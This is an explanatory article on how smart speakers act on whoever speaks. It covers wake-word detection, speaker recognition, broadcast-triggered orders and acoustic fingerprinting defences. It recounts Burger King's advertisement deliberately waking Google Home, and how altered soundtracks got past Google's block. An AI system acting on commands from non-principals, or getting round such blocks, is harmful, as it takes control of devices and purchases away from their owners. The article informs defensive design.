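# Voice assistants and home devices that obey whoever speaks

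## How a voice assistant turns a sound into an action

A voice assistant is software that listens for spoken requests and answers or acts on them. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini for Home. Voice assistants run on phones, watches, cars and smart speakers, which are internet-connected loudspeakers with microphones that sit in a kitchen or living room and listen for speech. The market research firm Parks Associates estimates that half of US households with internet access own a smart speaker, with or without a screen (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026).

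The owner of such a device can play music, order groceries, dim a lamp or open a garage door by voice, and so can other people. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that "anyone speaking to Alexa can operate those products". That includes children and visitors, and the words can also come from a television. How a device handles each of these sources depends on the steps between the microphone and the action, and on which of those steps, if any, check who is speaking.

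### From the microphone to the lamp

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides a voice-controlled system into three parts: voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. In the first part, a microphone converts sound into an electrical signal, and circuits amplify, filter and digitise it. Software then removes frequencies beyond the range of human hearing and discards stretches too faint to identify. The system then waits until someone presses a button or says a set word or phrase, called the wake word, before it treats what follows as a request.

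Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes how an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, handles the question "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park". The Echo keeps a short stretch of sound in temporary memory, continuously overwriting it, while software on the device searches for the wake word. When the software finds a match, the Echo lights a blue ring and starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word. The servers, which have more computing power, check for the wake word again and stop processing the audio if they cannot confirm it.

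Next, speech recognition works out what the person said. It produces several possible transcripts, such as Amazon's example "watt is the whether in men lo park", and gives each a confidence score. Alexa acts on the transcript with the highest score. A language-understanding stage then matches the text to an intent, a type of request such as Weather, and fills in the details the intent needs, here a place and a time. Alexa passes the intent and details to a skill, an add-on program from Amazon or an outside developer. The skill fetches the forecast and returns a written answer, which Alexa converts to speech.

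A request that changes something in the house needs extra steps at the end. In an example from Amazon's developer documentation, which involves a kitchen light, Alexa sends the lamp maker's software a message called a directive. The directive specifies the lamp, the operation and the new setting, and includes information that authenticates the customer. The software checks that information and then adjusts the light.

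According to Amazon's *Validate and Use Access Tokens in Smart Home and Video Code*, the directive contains an access token, a string of characters tied to the account that the customer linked to Alexa during set-up. The lamp maker can use a valid token to confirm that the account exists and is still linked. Amazon's sample of this part of the message has fields for the token, the lamp's identifier and some optional data, but none for the speaker's identity. The lamp therefore turns off on the account holder's authority, whoever gave the command.

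Lei, Tu and colleagues had already criticised this arrangement in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2017). They found that a garage-door controller, a light bulb, a plug, a switch and a thermostat from well-known makers all worked through Alexa under their default names, so anyone could guess the command for the garage ("My Door", "Open"). The makers' servers treated every command from Alexa as legitimate. Each part of the chain relied on the part before it to screen requests, and the first part was a microphone open to the room.

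### Detecting the wake word

Apple has described its detector for the phrase "Hey Siri" in unusual detail. The microphone signal becomes a stream of 16,000 samples a second. The detector cuts this stream into frames of about a hundredth of a second and records how the sound energy in each frame is spread across high and low frequencies. A neural network takes in about twenty frames at a time, or a fifth of a second of sound, and estimates the probability of each of about twenty classes of sound: the successive pieces of "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech.

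These estimates say only which sound is probably present at one moment. To find the whole phrase, the detector adds them up along the order in which the sounds should come:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the running score for having reached the i-th sound of the phrase at frame t, and q(i, t) is the network's score (a log probability) for that sound at that frame. The term s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. Apple derives both from how long each sound lasts in recorded speech. At every frame the formula keeps the higher-scoring option, staying or moving on. The score for the last sound becomes high only if the right sounds occur in the right order and at plausible lengths. If that score exceeds a threshold, the detector wakes Siri.

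An iPhone checks for "Hey Siri" in two stages to save its battery. A small network, with five layers of 32 units in early versions, runs all day on a low-power chip. When its score passes a threshold, the main processor wakes and repeats the test with layers of 192 units. Apple's servers then check the phrase again with the main speech recogniser. If it transcribes something else, such as "Hey Seriously", the servers send a signal that puts the phone back to sleep.

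The threshold has to balance two errors. A false accept occurs when a device wakes to sound that did not contain its wake word. Apple gives "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as phrases that can set off Siri, and Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification* lists "Alex", "Alexis" and "election" for Alexa. A false reject occurs when a device fails to respond to its enrolled person, the one who recorded voice samples for it. Noise, such as that in a moving car, makes false rejects more common. The scores of genuine and false wake phrases overlap, so a "Hey Siri" partly drowned out by traffic may score lower than a clear "are you serious" spoken beside the phone. If Apple raises the threshold enough to exclude the false phrase, Siri will also miss some genuine ones. A larger network separates the two groups better and can reduce both errors, but for any given network, moving the threshold reduces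 one error by increasing the other.

Makers have found ways to ease the trade-off between missed calls and false alarms. When a sound scores just below the threshold for waking, an iPhone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, on the assumption that a person it missed will try again. The choice of wake word also helps. David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, said in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016) that the hard consonant in "Alexa" was important for making sure the device woke only when someone called it. Apple aims for as few as one false alarm a week, and needs thousands of hours of recordings to measure a rate that low.

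Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* use the term "false wake" both when a device wakes to the name "Alex" and when it wakes to someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television. The first is a false accept in the sense above. In the second, the detector correctly recognized the wake word, so no threshold setting helps.

### What someone said and who said it

Speech recognition identifies the words, while speaker recognition uses the sound of the voice to identify who said them. Apple describes the difference as "what was spoken" versus "who is speaking". A system can be very good at identifying words without doing anything to identify the speaker. To set up speaker recognition, a user records sample phrases (five for Siri) in a step called enrolment, and the device uses them to make a voice profile, a stored description of that person's voice. When the phone later detects "Hey Siri", it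 measures how close the new voice is to the profile and applies another threshold. Mistaking another person's voice for the enrolled user's is called an imposter accept.

Apple built the detector to respond to anyone nearby who said the phrase. It then added enrolment and this comparison to reduce the annoyance of phones waking for the wrong people, not to act as a lock.

In 2017 the two leading designs differed in whose voice could wake them. The Echo, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, accepted "Alexa" from anyone who spoke clearly and loudly enough. Siri responded to "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it, or mostly so, by Apple's more cautious account. Once awake, Siri turned the rest of the sentence into text with methods that work for any voice, so the owner could say "Hey Siri" and somebody else could finish the request. Apple confirmed in 2018 that the system it was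 describing used only the trigger phrase to recognise the speaker, though its researchers were by then experimenting with the whole utterance.

Lei and colleagues used their own equipment to test whether an Echo would respond to any voice. Volunteers of both sexes, several ethnic groups and ages from the teens upward asked an Echo Dot what day it was, and the device answered all of them. It also answered five synthetic voices at four speeds, played from laptops, phones, an MP3 player and a home theatre system. In a further trial, with nobody present, the Echo took commands from a Bluetooth loudspeaker up to eight metres away, the distance at which the sound fell below about 60 decibels. The question about the day was harmless and the trials were small, but larger ones were unnecessary because the service had no step that could reject a voice.

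### Whose instructions count

A principal is a person whose instructions a system is meant to act on. A phone usually has one, but a speaker in a shared kitchen has several people who might count as principals, with different claims to having their instructions followed.

The account holder registered the device, linked the lamps and supplied the payment card. Amazon ties requests to that person's account, and voice purchasing is on by default. Other residents also expect to use the device, but not always for everything. A ten-year-old, for example, may be entitled to use the lamps but not the card. Guests have whatever authority the household gives them, usually over small things and for the length of their stay. A passer-by who shouts through an open window has no authority. A recording cannot be a principal, though the voice on it may belong to one. Google warns that its speakers may mistake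 a recording for the owner and reveal personal information.

So being a principal depends on the order as well as the person. A device that is to obey the right people needs to settle four things before it acts:

1. The address check: did someone mean these words for the device?
2. The liveness check: is a live person speaking, as opposed to a recording, a broadcast or a synthetic voice?
3. The identity check: who is it?
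4. The permission check: may that person order this?

Speech can pass one check and fail another. A recording of the owner may pass the identity check but should fail the liveness check. A resident talking about a friend named Alexa is a live, familiar speaker but is not addressing the device. A child whom the device recognises correctly may still have no authority to buy anything. For such cases, Amazon now lets owners limit some purchases to chosen voices, according to its *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*.

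The wake word works as a name, so it provides evidence for the address check but not for the other three. Lei and colleagues call it a weak password because the Echo of the time offered only four: "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer". The comparison shows how easily a stranger could give the device a command, but a password is secret and the wake word was never meant to be.

### "Turn off the lights"

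Suppose a 2017 Echo controls the lamps in a living room. On three different evenings, it picks up the words "Alexa, turn off the lights", once from the owner, once from a dinner guest, and once from a character in a television drama.

| Check | Owner | Guest | Television | What the Echo tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes | Yes | No, the line belongs to the drama | Only whether the sound contained "Alexa" |
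| Liveness | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Identity | Account holder | Visitor | Nobody in the room | Nothing |
| Permission | Yes | Yes, in most homes | No | Only whether the lamps belonged to a linked account |

The lamps go out on all three evenings, provided the television is loud enough and Amazon has not blocked that particular broadcast. Amazon's servers check for the wake word a second time, but this may not prevent the lamps from going out, because the audio does contain the word. Amazon gives developers a ready-made set of phrases for switching devices on and off, each with a matching directive, and the directive is the same on all three evenings.

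It hardly matters if anyone can control a lamp by voice. Most hosts want guests to be able to turn off the lights, and a room that goes dark during a film is only a nuisance. But voice commands reached a garage door the same way in tests by Lei and colleagues, and they also reached Amazon's shop. The television cases that made the news in 2017, a presenter's remark about a dollhouse and a Burger King advertisement, belong in the table's fourth column.

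### Why makers left the devices open

Amazon wanted a device that anyone could use. Limp told Fortune that the model was the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers any crew member who speaks to it from anywhere on the ship. When asked whether Alexa should work equally well for anybody in the room, he said it should, although it would improve with use. He said Alexa was still a long way from being able to tell one member of a couple from the other.

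Obeying whoever speaks has considerable advantages. A light switch works for whoever touches it, and a household that replaces its switches with a voice assistant will expect the same. If the device required enrolment, a babysitter could not turn on the hall light. Apple also stresses that people can make requests while cooking or driving, which would be much less convenient if they had to give a code or press a button. Amazon had a commercial reason to keep requests easy as well. Limp said that the company sold its devices roughly at cost and made its money when customers used them to buy things.

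Lei and colleagues also suggest that checking voices may have been too difficult or expensive. They note that a voice changes with age, illness and tiredness, and that an attacker can replay a recording of it. They were writing from outside the company, but the dates are consistent with their explanation. Fortune (2017) reported in February 2017 that no mainstream smart speaker could tell the members of a household apart. In April, Hamel (2017) announced in *Tomato, tomahto. Google Home now supports multiple users* that Google's speaker could distinguish up to six people. Alexa followed in October, according to Android Authority's *Alexa can now recognize your voice and give personalized answers* (2017). Both companies presented the feature as a way to give each person the right playlist or calendar. Someone whose voice matched no profile could still use the device, and Google still tells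 owners that a guest may be able to wake their speakers.

Lei and colleagues also note that designers may have assumed that only members of the household could make a sound that reached the device. Someone standing in the street often can't, but a television can, and in many homes it is in the same room as the device and plays speech for hours a day.

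## Commands from television, radio and advertisements

Broadcast commands set off household devices before most homes had a smart speaker. In June 2014 Microsoft ran a television advertisement for its Xbox One games console in which the actor Aaron Paul says "Xbox On". That phrase switches the console on if the owner has a Kinect, an accessory that responds to voice and movement. The BBC's *E3* report that month collected complaints from owners whose consoles had started up during the advertisement. A British technology blogger wrote that his Xbox came on and then switched off his television by infrared. In November 2013 another owner had posted a video in which an internet advertisement containing the words "Xbox go to Dead Rising 3" launched that game on his console.

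The evidence consists of owners' posts and videos, and nobody counted how many owners were affected. Engadget's *Aaron Paul is messing with people's Xbox Ones* (2014) said that "more than a few" had commented on Twitter. In January 2017 The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* went further, saying that people had blamed the advertisement for starting consoles across the United States, and launching the game Titanfall, every time it aired. Neither of the two reports from 2014 mentions Titanfall or says that the advertisement started consoles every time it aired.

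After NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast a story about Alexa, listeners wrote in to say that their Echoes had also responded. The presenter Rachel Martin read out letters from them in NPR's *Listen Up* (2016). Roy Hagar wrote that the story had made Alexa reset his thermostat to 70 degrees. Jeff Finan, who kept his radio beside his Echo, had trouble following the story because the Echo began playing an NPR news summary. Martin then jokingly told Alexa, on the air, to pledge "lots and lots of money" to its local station. Ten months later, viewers in San Diego complained that a broadcast had made their Echoes try to spend money.

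### The dollhouse

The San Diego broadcast concerned a six-year-old girl in Dallas. According to The Register, her parents' Amazon account recorded her asking the family's Echo, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" The family later received a KidKraft Sparkle Mansion dollhouse, priced at about $160, and four pounds of sugar cookies. E-Commerce Times' *Burger King Ad Creates Whopper of a Mess for Google Home* adds that the girl confirmed the order and that her mother laughed it off, taking it as a reminder to set up parental controls.

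On Thursday, January 5, 2017, a morning programme on the San Diego station CW6 covered the story. The presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Viewers then complained to the station that their Echoes had tried to order dollhouses.

Patton was talking to his audience about a child, and by most accounts he said "ordered me", which is not a command. But "ordered me" and "order me" sound almost the same in quick speech. Several outlets printed his words as "order me", and speech recognition could easily have transcribed them the same way. Once the Echo had detected "Alexa", it had no way to detect that the rest of the sentence was meant for somebody else.

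It is unclear how many devices responded. Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) repeated the station's statement that viewers "all over San Diego" had complained. But Hackett's *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (2017) cited the technology site The Verge, which had spoken to the station and wrote that "a handful" of people had reported attempted purchases. Patton told The Verge that he did not think any device had completed a purchase.

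The qualification that devices had "tried to" order dollhouses soon disappeared. Fox News used those words in its text but left them out of its headline. In other versions, stunned viewers had bought the toy. By February, a reader was asking the fact-checking site Snopes whether a broadcast had really caused orders for "hundreds of doll houses".

### What Snopes found

Snopes began with the girl's own request. Her mother had shown a reporter the Alexa log, and a video of the log appeared to show that Alexa had not ordered anything in reply to the request. Alexa answered, "Sorry, I couldn't find the answer to your question".

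Snopes then tried to reproduce the order on two Alexa devices. The girl's full sentence made Alexa shuffle songs by the band Bauhaus. Alexa either failed to understand shorter versions or played a sample of a recording called "Dollhouse Sounds". Only the word "order" seemed able to start a purchase, and Alexa then showed the item and its price and asked for a spoken yes or no. Snopes reached this confirmation step at least three times without buying a dollhouse by accident. It also failed to order two products with one request, which the story of the dollhouse and the cookies seemed to require. Amazon also said that a customer had to ask Alexa to order a product and then confirm with a "yes".

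These tests are less decisive about Dallas than about San Diego. Snopes published them on February 7, a month after the broadcast, and Amazon could have changed the software on its servers by then. The log entry also covers only one request. The girl may have said more, including the word "order" and a "yes", which would fit the report that she confirmed the purchase. The evidence for the delivery is the family's account, and nothing Snopes found contradicts it. But the log does undermine the idea that one innocent question was enough to buy a dollhouse.

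In San Diego, each purchase would have needed a "yes" after Patton's remark, either from the television at the right moment or from someone in the room. Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none. The complaints and the way an Echo worked at the time are good evidence that the broadcast activated devices and that some started an order. There is no good evidence of mass orders or of any completed order.

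The confirmation step worked better against the television than against the child, because a broadcast can answer Alexa's question only by coincidence, while a six-year-old who wants a dollhouse can say yes. The step does not verify who answered or whether that person may spend the money.

### An order for cat food

A British case later that year is better documented. In an Amazon television advertisement for the Echo Dot, a small version of the Echo, a man said "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food". Alexa replied that it had found the product and asked whether he would like to buy it. A viewer who saw the advertisement on October 5, 2017 complained to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) that it had made their Echo Dot place an order.

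Amazon confirmed that the viewer's device had a purchase order for Purina cat food from that day, which the customer had cancelled immediately. This case is stronger than the San Diego one, where the public evidence consists of complaints relayed by a television station, because Amazon itself took the order and confirmed it, although its advertisement was under investigation.

Amazon told the ASA that it marked its advertisements so that they would not trigger customers' devices, but the marking evidently failed in this home. Amazon also said that a purchase took effect only if the customer confirmed it, and that its system would automatically have cancelled and refunded an unconfirmed order. The ASA accepted this, concluded that a purchase could not go through without the account owner's knowledge, and rejected the complaint that the advertisement was socially irresponsible. The Drum's *Amazon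 TV ad dodges ASA ban* (2018) described the case as the regulator's first ruling on a television advertisement that had accidentally activated a voice assistant.

The ruling depended on Amazon's description of its own safeguards and concerned a purchase. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a thermostat, since Hagar's changed its setting without asking him to confirm.

### The Whopper advertisement

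In April 2017 Burger King deliberately set off devices, as Amazon and CW6 had done by mistake. In a 15-second advertisement made with the agency David, an actor in a Burger King uniform says there is not enough time to explain all the fresh ingredients in a Whopper, the chain's best-known hamburger. He beckons the camera closer and asks, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?"

"OK Google" was the wake phrase for Google Home, Google's smart speaker, and for some Android phones. The ad asked about "the Whopper burger" because "What is a Whopper?" would have produced a dictionary definition, while the longer phrase led Google Home to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the sandwich. That sentence had recently changed. Kell (2017), in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, quoted the new version, which described a flame-grilled patty of "100%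 beef with no preservatives or fillers" and listed the toppings.

Burger King's advertisement, the Wikipedia article and Google's software all changed within about a week. The main accounts are the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*, Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017), and articles in the Las Vegas Review-Journal and E-Commerce Times.

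| When (April 2017, US Eastern time) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 | An account named "Burger King Corporation" adds phrases such as "America's favourite burger" to the Whopper article. Another edit soon restores the old text. | BBC |
| The same week | An account named "Fermachado123" rewrites the article to list the ingredients. | E-Commerce Times |
| April 12, before the release | A writer for The Verge alters the article as a test. Google Home reads out the new text within minutes. | Consumerist |
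| April 12, noon | Burger King releases the advertisement. Within minutes, strangers begin to rewrite the article. | E-Commerce Times |
| April 12, about 3 p.m. | Google Home still lights up when the advertisement plays, but no longer answers. | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| April 12, late evening | Burger King broadcasts altered versions during two talk shows and says that they trigger the speakers again. | Las Vegas Review-Journal |

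The username Fermachado123 closely resembles the name of Fernando Machado, then a senior marketing executive at Burger King. The company neither confirmed nor denied that he had made the edit. Eleven volunteer Wikipedia editors signed an open letter asking Burger King to apologise and to disclose any other accounts it used. They pointed out that Wikipedia forbids promotional text and requires paid editors to say who pays them. They also asked for an apology from The Verge, whose test edit had stayed up longer than any of the later pranks.

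Those pranks were possible because anyone could edit the Wikipedia article that Burger King's advertisement prompted speakers to read aloud in people's homes. Engadget (2017) found the patty described as "100% rat and toenail clippings". Other edits added cyanide or a "medium-sized child" to the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* (2017). Wikipedia's editors removed the jokes, restored a plain description and locked the page. Depending on when a speaker responded that afternoon, its owner could have heard an advertisement, an insult or an ordinary encyclopaedia entry.

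### How the block failed

Google never publicly confirmed that it had blocked the advertisement, and told the BBC only that it had no involvement in the campaign. But the speakers' behaviour suggests that it had blocked it. The advertisement still woke them and its question went to Google's servers, which returned no answer, although a person who asked the same question aloud did get one. MediaPost's *Burger King's Whopper Of A Voice-Activated Misfire* quotes Variety's explanation that Google had probably added the recording to an internal list of sounds to ignore.

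Burger King got around Google's block by changing the recording. A spokeswoman told the BBC that the new version used a "different intonation". Adland (2017) counted at least three new soundtracks, including one with a woman's voice and a very high-pitched one. The agency had expected Google to react. It wrote in its entry for the Cannes Lions (2017), an advertising award, that it had planned the whole campaign around a 24-hour period and kept other versions ready.

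Google had blocked one recording, but its speakers still could not detect when a voice came from a television. They treated the same question in a new voice as a new request from a new person.

The campaign may not have delivered its message. The agency's entry shows that Google blocked the original recording before its television debut. Wikipedia's editors had removed the promotional sentence by the time the altered versions aired that night. The broadcasts may well have made speakers read out a description of the Whopper, but probably Wikipedia's own rather than the promotional one. Smallbones (2021), in *Fernando, governance, and rugby*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, doubted that any potential customer had ever heard the inserted text.

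The Cannes entry claimed large results all the same:

- 9.3 billion "global impressions"
- $35 million in US media
- a 500% increase in mentions of the brand
- 10 million online views within 48 hours and 15 million in total

These are the agency's own figures, from its entry for an award, and they measure publicity. An impression is one opportunity to see something, so the first figure can exceed the number of people on Earth. According to the entry, the advertisement "targeted" 700,000 Google Home devices and triggered "thousands", but the entry does not explain how the triggered devices were counted.

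The entry also states that within days Google Home began to recognise "up to 6 voices only". That misdescribes the feature Google announced that month, which personalised answers but did not block other voices.

### Whose device is it?

Digiday's *Watch out, Burger King's using TV spots to trigger your Google Home* noted that the speaker's answer turned Burger King's 15-second advertisement into a 30-second one without the company paying for more airtime. Burger King's president, José Cil, called it "a cool way to connect directly with our guests". The company also wanted people to talk about the stunt, and annoyed viewers and even Google's block helped with that. It reported a 300% rise in "social conversation" on Twitter from one day to the next.

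Somebody else's advertisement played on a speaker that the owner had bought and put in the living room, using the owner's electricity and internet connection. Greg Hedges, a strategist at the voice technology agency Rain, told Digiday that the effect was like an app appearing on your phone that you had not downloaded. The comparison is a good one because the harm is the loss of control. Hearing a sentence about a hamburger does an owner almost no harm, but an owner who cannot prevent it cannot prevent a more harmful one either.

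Price (2017), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, argued in *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* that the wake phrase exists to let owners decide when a microphone in their home begins to send speech to a company, and that an advertiser who says the phrase makes that decision for them. He also suggested that Google probably had transcripts of any intimate conversations held during the advertisement. His main argument does not depend on this claim, which goes too far because a spoken question lasts a few seconds and would capture a fragment of a conversation at most.

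Adland thought Burger King's campaign clever and funny, and one commenter at MediaPost argued that the company was only being playful. AdExchanger's *Could Burger King's Stunt Lead To Stricter Protocol Around Voice Activated Ads?* cites an industry survey in which more than half of consumers accepted advertisements on internet-connected devices in return for something such as a coupon. Burger King, however, offered device owners nothing in return and did not ask for their consent.

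Adland also pointed out that the block showed Google could decide, remotely and without telling anyone, which requests a speaker in someone's home would answer. Most owners were presumably glad of the block on this occasion. But the dispute was between an advertiser and a manufacturer, and owners could do little except mute the television or unplug the speaker.

Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded that no law appeared to prevent such an advertisement. Roberts also reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had declined a privacy group's request to investigate whether always-on devices broke wiretapping or consumer protection rules. Price called the advertisement a hack and "malware disguised as TV ads", but looked to state and local lawmakers for new rules.

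Google was poorly placed to complain about the idea, because its own Super Bowl advertisement for Google Home, shown two months earlier, had set off viewers' speakers with lines that included "Okay, Google, turn off the lights". Price thought this was an accident. Scott Linzer, an executive at the marketing agency iCrossing, told AdExchanger that he wondered what would happen if his eight-year-old watched an online video containing a command to turn the heating up to 90 degrees. He wanted manufacturers to make their devices ignore commands from television and video, and to penalise advertisers who tried to trigger them anyway.

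### Commands that outlast the programme

In the first episode of its 21st season, broadcast in September 2017, the animated comedy *South Park* made a running joke of characters giving commands to Alexa and other assistants. *Amazon Echo Owners Were Pranked by South Park* (Pullen, 2017) reported that the episode set reminders and alarms and added shopping-list items on viewers' Echo and Google Home devices. *South Park Pulls a Burger King, Sets off Amazon Alexa* (2017) reproduces posts from viewers, including one whose device had set a 7 a.m. alarm and added an obscene item to his shopping list.

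The evidence is again posts from amused owners, which show that the effect occurred but not how often. The type of command is new, however. When a television turns off a lamp, the people in the room notice at once and can turn it back on. An alarm goes off the next morning, and a reminder can appear days later, when its owner may not connect it with a cartoon. Setting an alarm also costs nothing, so there is less reason for a device to ask for confirmation than before a purchase.

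### Counting accidental activations

Owners wrote to NPR, rang CW6 or posted on Twitter because they had noticed something odd. Such complaints cannot show how often broadcasts activate devices, because they omit activations that happened in an empty room or ended before anyone noticed, and they favour the funny ones. They also tend to involve broadcasts that contain the wake word, so they provide little evidence about false accepts, in which a device mistakes other sounds for the wake word.

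Two 2020 studies, *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues) and *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, played hours of television to smart speakers and counted the accidental activations. Researchers using this method know what was played and for how long, and they don't have to rely on complaints from users.

Dubois and colleagues, who worked at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London, were mainly concerned with privacy, since a speaker that wakes by mistake may transmit sound from the room without the owner noticing. They published preliminary findings online, then replaced them in July 2020 after improving their method of analysis, so figures from the earlier version are out of date. Both studies tested the speakers and software of their time, and manufacturers can change a wake-word detector with an update.

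## How makers stop devices from answering a broadcast

Amazon's 2019 Super Bowl advertisement showed the actor Forest Whitaker asking an electric toothbrush with Alexa to play his podcast. The game usually draws about 100 million viewers, and some of them had an Echo within range of the television. Because the advertisement contained the wake word, Amazon taught its system to recognise that recording and ignore it, a technique called acoustic fingerprinting. Other researchers have tried to work out from a person's words and manner of speaking whether they are talking to a device.

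### Turning a recording into a fingerprint

An acoustic fingerprint is a pattern of ones and zeros computed from a sound. Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name* (2019) traces Amazon's method to Haitsma and Kalker's *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (2002). Haitsma and Kalker, researchers at the electronics company Philips, wanted a phone to identify a song from a few seconds of radio.

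Their software cuts the sound into overlapping frames of 0.37 seconds, with a new frame starting every 11.6 milliseconds. In each frame it measures the energy in 33 frequency bands between 300 and 2,000 hertz. It then compares two neighbouring bands in two successive frames:

D = [E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)]

Here E(n, m) is the energy in band m of frame n. The software writes a 1 if D is positive and a 0 otherwise. The 33 bands give 32 bits per frame, so 256 frames, or about three seconds of sound, give a fingerprint of 8,192 bits.

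Suppose two neighbouring bands have energies of 6 and 4 in one frame, and 9 and 5 in the next. The gap between them has grown from 2 to 4, so D is 2 and the bit is 1. If a vacuum cleaner adds 1 unit to the last of those four energies, D falls to 1 and the bit stays the same. If it adds 3 units, D becomes −1 and the bit flips. Turning up the television multiplies all four energies by the same factor, which does not change the sign of D, so the same advertisement gives much the same fingerprint at any volume.

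### How many bits may differ

The software compares two fingerprints by their bit error rate, which is the share of bits that differ. Unrelated sounds have a rate of about 50%, because about half their bits match by chance, and Amazon finds about the same rate between two separate utterances of "Alexa". Haitsma and Kalker count two clips as the same recording if the rate is below 35%, or about 2,867 of the 8,192 bits.

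Amazon might store three seconds of an advertisement that an Echo later picks up from a television across the room. If echoes and the television's loudspeaker flip 1,200 bits (15%), the clip matches. With a dishwasher running and people talking, the count might reach 2,800 (34%), which still matches, but 2,900 would exceed the 35% limit. Noise would have to scramble about 70% of the bits to reach that limit, because a completely scrambled bit still comes out right half the time.

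Haitsma and Kalker measured how much various kinds of damage changed the fingerprints of four pieces of music.

| Change to the recording | Bits that differ | Still a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied through an analogue tape recorder | 6–11% | Yes |
| Heavily compressed as an MP3 | 10–17% | Yes |
| Tempo changed by 4%, same pitch | 17–21% | Yes |
| Sent over a mobile phone with poor reception | 25–32% | Yes |
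| Speed changed by 1%, pitch included | 10–26% | Yes |
| Speed changed by 4%, pitch included | 36–47% | No |

A person might barely notice the change in the last row. But raising the pitch moves energy into different bands, and changing the speed shifts the frames out of line, so the software compares the wrong parts of the sound. The problem is more basic when an actor records the same line again, because the sound is new and its fingerprint differs from the stored one in about half its bits.

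That would explain how Burger King's altered soundtracks got past Google's block in 2017. SiliconANGLE's *Google forced to block Burger King after it trolls Home smart speaker* (2017) guessed that Google had blocked the actor's "voiceprint", but a block on his voice should still have worked when he changed his intonation.

The length of the clip also affects the chance of an accidental match. Haitsma and Kalker put the chance that two unrelated three-second clips match at about 4 in 100 billion billion. "Alexa" on its own lasts perhaps 0.7 seconds and produces a fingerprint of about 1,900 bits. By the same formula, the chance of an accidental match rises to about six in a million for each comparison, which is too high for a company that compares millions of requests with a large library. Amazon therefore extends the fingerprint as the audio arrives and requires a longer stretch when the audio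 is noisy.

Fingerprinting was developed for music, and it works less well on speech. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on almost 45,000 recordings of people reading aloud. With loud background noise, the best method, a neural network called GraFPrint, correctly identified 60% of speech fingerprints. Its developers had reported 98% for music at the same noise level. A classical program, audfprint, identified 34% of the speech, and almost none once the researchers shifted the pitch by half a semitone, the smallest shift they tried. GraFPrint still identified about 98% after a whole-semitone shift, so a newer method might identify a clip that someone has slightly sped up or slowed down. It probably would not identify a new performance by another actor.

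### Matching the same sound from many homes

Amazon can fingerprint its own advertisements in advance, but it can't do that for a joke on a live talk show. It detects live broadcasts by looking for identical sound in many homes at once, since two families almost never produce the same sound at the same moment.

Amazon applied for a patent on this idea in June 2016, before the San Diego dollhouse broadcast of January 2017. *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system* (Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens when two Echoes send audio to Amazon's servers within a short time of each other. The servers confirm that the devices belong to different customers, fingerprint both clips and calculate the bit error rate between the fingerprints. If the rate is low enough, they stop transcribing the audio, send both devices back to listening for the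 wake word and keep the fingerprint so that they can reject later copies. Another Amazon patent, *Audible command filtering* (Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe, 2017), covers ignoring wake words from television and radio and was issued twelve days after the broadcast. The patents don't show whether Amazon's products used these methods at the time.

By 2019 Amazon was using several checks, one after another:

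1. Most Echo devices compare each "Alexa" with a small set of fingerprints from advertisements that Amazon expects to be on air. A match at this stage means that the device never wakes. The set is small because the processor in an Echo is weak.
2. Amazon's servers compare the audio with a much larger library, and can also use the words after "Alexa".
3. The servers compare it with a fraction of the other requests arriving at about the same time. If it matches requests from at least two other customers, they treat it as a broadcast.
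4. The servers keep the fingerprints of newly discovered broadcasts for a while, so that they can reject a clip that people play later.

A reporter tested this for Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking* by replaying a clip of the comedian Stephen Colbert saying on television, "Alexa, buy 20 bundles of Bounty paper towels, overnight shipping!" An Echo Dot woke briefly and then turned itself off, as expected if only the servers recognise the sound. This was one trial of one clip, but the result agrees with Amazon's description.

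According to Fortune (2018), Amazon said its matching could prevent 80 to 90% of devices from responding to a broadcast it did not expect. At that rate, if a talk show set off 100,000 Echoes, 10,000 to 20,000 would still answer. Some failures are probably unavoidable, since there is nothing to match the first requests against.

Broadcasts that reach few homes are even harder to detect. Amazon does not give the fraction of requests it compares, but suppose it is one in ten. If 100 other homes send the same clip, the servers are almost certain to find the two matches they need. If only ten do, the chance is about 26%. A local morning programme that wakes a handful of speakers could therefore go undetected. The servers also have little to compare when people watch a new video at different times.

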